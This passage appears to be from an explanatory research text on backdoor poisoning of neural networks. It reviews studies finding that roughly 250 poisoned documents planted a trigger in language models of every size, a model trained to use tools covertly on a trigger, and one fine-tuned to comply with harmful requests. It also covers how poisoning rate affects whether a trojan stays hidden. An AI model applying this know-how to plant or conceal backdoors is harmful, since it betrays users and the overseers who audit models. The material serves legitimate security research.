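Neither the size of a network nor its type consistently predicts how vulnerable it is. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, GPT-2 was more vulnerable to the attack than larger models with about seven billion weights. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used *TrojanZoo*, their platform for comparing attacks and defences, to run eight attacks on three convolutional networks. Three of the attacks worked about equally well on all three networks. Overall, ResNet-18 was the most vulnerable, followed by DenseNet-121 and then VGG-13, although DenseNet-121 has more than six times as many layers as ResNet-18.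 The researchers thought that the shortcut connections in ResNet and DenseNet carry useful features, and the trigger with them, through the network more effectively. Abad and colleagues, however, found that a VGG network was the easiest of their four to trojan.

The way clean and poisoned images were combined in training made a larger difference. Pang and colleagues repeated the *BadNets* attack with a faint trigger and tried three ways of combining them. The attack succeeded 59.3% of the time when they shuffled the poisoned images into the dataset, and 72.4% when they put each poisoned image in the same training batch as its clean original. It succeeded only 21.6% of the time when they calculated the loss on poisoned images separately and gave it 1% of the weight, probably because each poisoned image then changed the network's parameters very little.

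When they also replaced the usual 3×3 square with nine pixels at random positions, the success rate of the same attack rose from 72.4% to 97.6%. If convolutional networks were vulnerable mainly because small filters match compact patches, scattering the pixels should have made the trigger harder to learn.

### The same number of documents at every size

The largest experiment on size is reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team trained transformer language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They gave larger models more data, as developers normally do, at about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight.

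The trojan was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They trained 72 models, three for each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents.

The trojan failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250, whatever the size of the model. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the trojan had required the same poisoning rate in every model, the largest would have needed about 5,400 documents.

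Model size could still matter, because the amount of clean data grew with the model. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, while extra clean data might dilute the poisoned examples, so the two effects could cancel out. The researchers partly checked this by training the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of data. The number of poisoned documents still mattered most.

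They found the same pattern with other trojans and at later stages of training. In one experiment, they continued training a partly trained model and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. A formula they fitted to these results implies that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset and 34 in the larger. They warned that other formulas might fit as well.

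The number of poisoned examples needed depends on other training settings. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. In the experiment that continued training a partly trained model, the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggested that a model may have to adjust its weights for the trojan a certain number of times in succession, and each batch provides only one adjustment, however many poisoned examples it contains. If so, the number of encounters with poisoned examples also matters, which fits the suspicion that shorter training partly protected the LSTM in the speech study.

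A trojan that is easy to insert may not last. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching trojan, which had almost disappeared after fine-tuning that taught the model to answer German questions in English.

### Poisoning rates and poisoning counts

Given these results, the poisoning rate is a poor measure of how hard an attack is. A rate of 10% means 5,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, but at most four poisoned series in a time series dataset of 40. Some of the weak results on small time series datasets may therefore be due more to a shortage of poisoned examples than to any resistance in the networks.

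Manoj and Blum's theorem had already pointed towards counts. It guarantees that an attack will work if the number of poisoned examples, m, is at least

C × (V + log(1/δ)) / ε

C is a constant, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the trojan may fail, and δ is the accepted risk that the whole attack fails. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifier could label in every possible way. The formula does not include the number of clean examples.

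But V usually grows with the network, so the guaranteed number grows too, while Souly and colleagues needed no more documents for larger models. The two results are compatible because the formula gives a sufficient number, and a smaller one may be enough. However, the theorem can't explain why 250 documents were enough at every size. Manoj and Blum acknowledged that arguments based on the VC dimension do not explain how neural networks generalise to new data.

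Later work also supports measuring poison by the number of examples rather than their share of the data, but its numbers differ. *SilentCall* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights, to use software tools covertly after a trigger. Its 161 runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. Near that threshold, the random starting point of training determined whether the model learned the trojan. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of whether the rate matters than the 2025 study, which had a hundredfold range.

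The figure of 250 therefore seems specific to one trojan and one training method. Anthropic likewise limits the finding to simple trojans with low-stakes effects.

The poisoning rate still affects how well a trojan stays hidden. Abad and colleagues found that higher rates reduced image networks' accuracy on clean inputs more. In *SilentCall*, the model learned from clean examples to behave normally without the trigger. An attacker who used more poisoned than clean examples risked producing a model that misbehaved all the time, which a user could easily notice.

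### What this predicts for a convolutional network and an LSTM

If spare capacity and training data explain most of the vulnerability, a convolutional network and an LSTM with the same number of weights, trained equally long on the same poisoned data, should both learn any clear trigger that is absent from clean data. The attack's success rate on both should approach 100% as the attacker adds poisoned examples. Adding clean data should make little difference to either. Stronger regularisation or a lower learning rate should make both harder to trojan. If two networks differ in size or training, matching them on both should shrink any gap in attack success.

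These explanations don't predict how many poisoned examples each network would need. Even if both networks had a memorisation capacity of at least one, the LSTM could need twice as many as the convolutional network. The finding that the number stays nearly constant comes from transformers and may not hold for other architectures.

Networks with the same number of weights may also differ in spare capacity. The 100-unit LSTM layer counted earlier has 80,400 weights and biases, while a convolutional layer with 100 filters, each three steps wide, has 30,100 if it reads the same 100 values per step. One LSTM layer is about as large as two or three of these convolutional layers, but the main task may not need the same share of the weights in each case. An experimenter could estimate spare capacity by deleting units from each network until clean accuracy fell, as in *Fine-Pruning*, but the comparison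 would be rough because that method suits LSTMs less well.

Memorisation capacity also does not measure how hard a rule is to learn by training. A tone at the start of a recording uses no more capacity than the same tone at the end, but an LSTM that reads forwards has to remember the early one for longer. The plain recurrent network is the clearest case. With the right weights it can store a trigger indefinitely, but vanishing gradients may prevent training from finding those weights.
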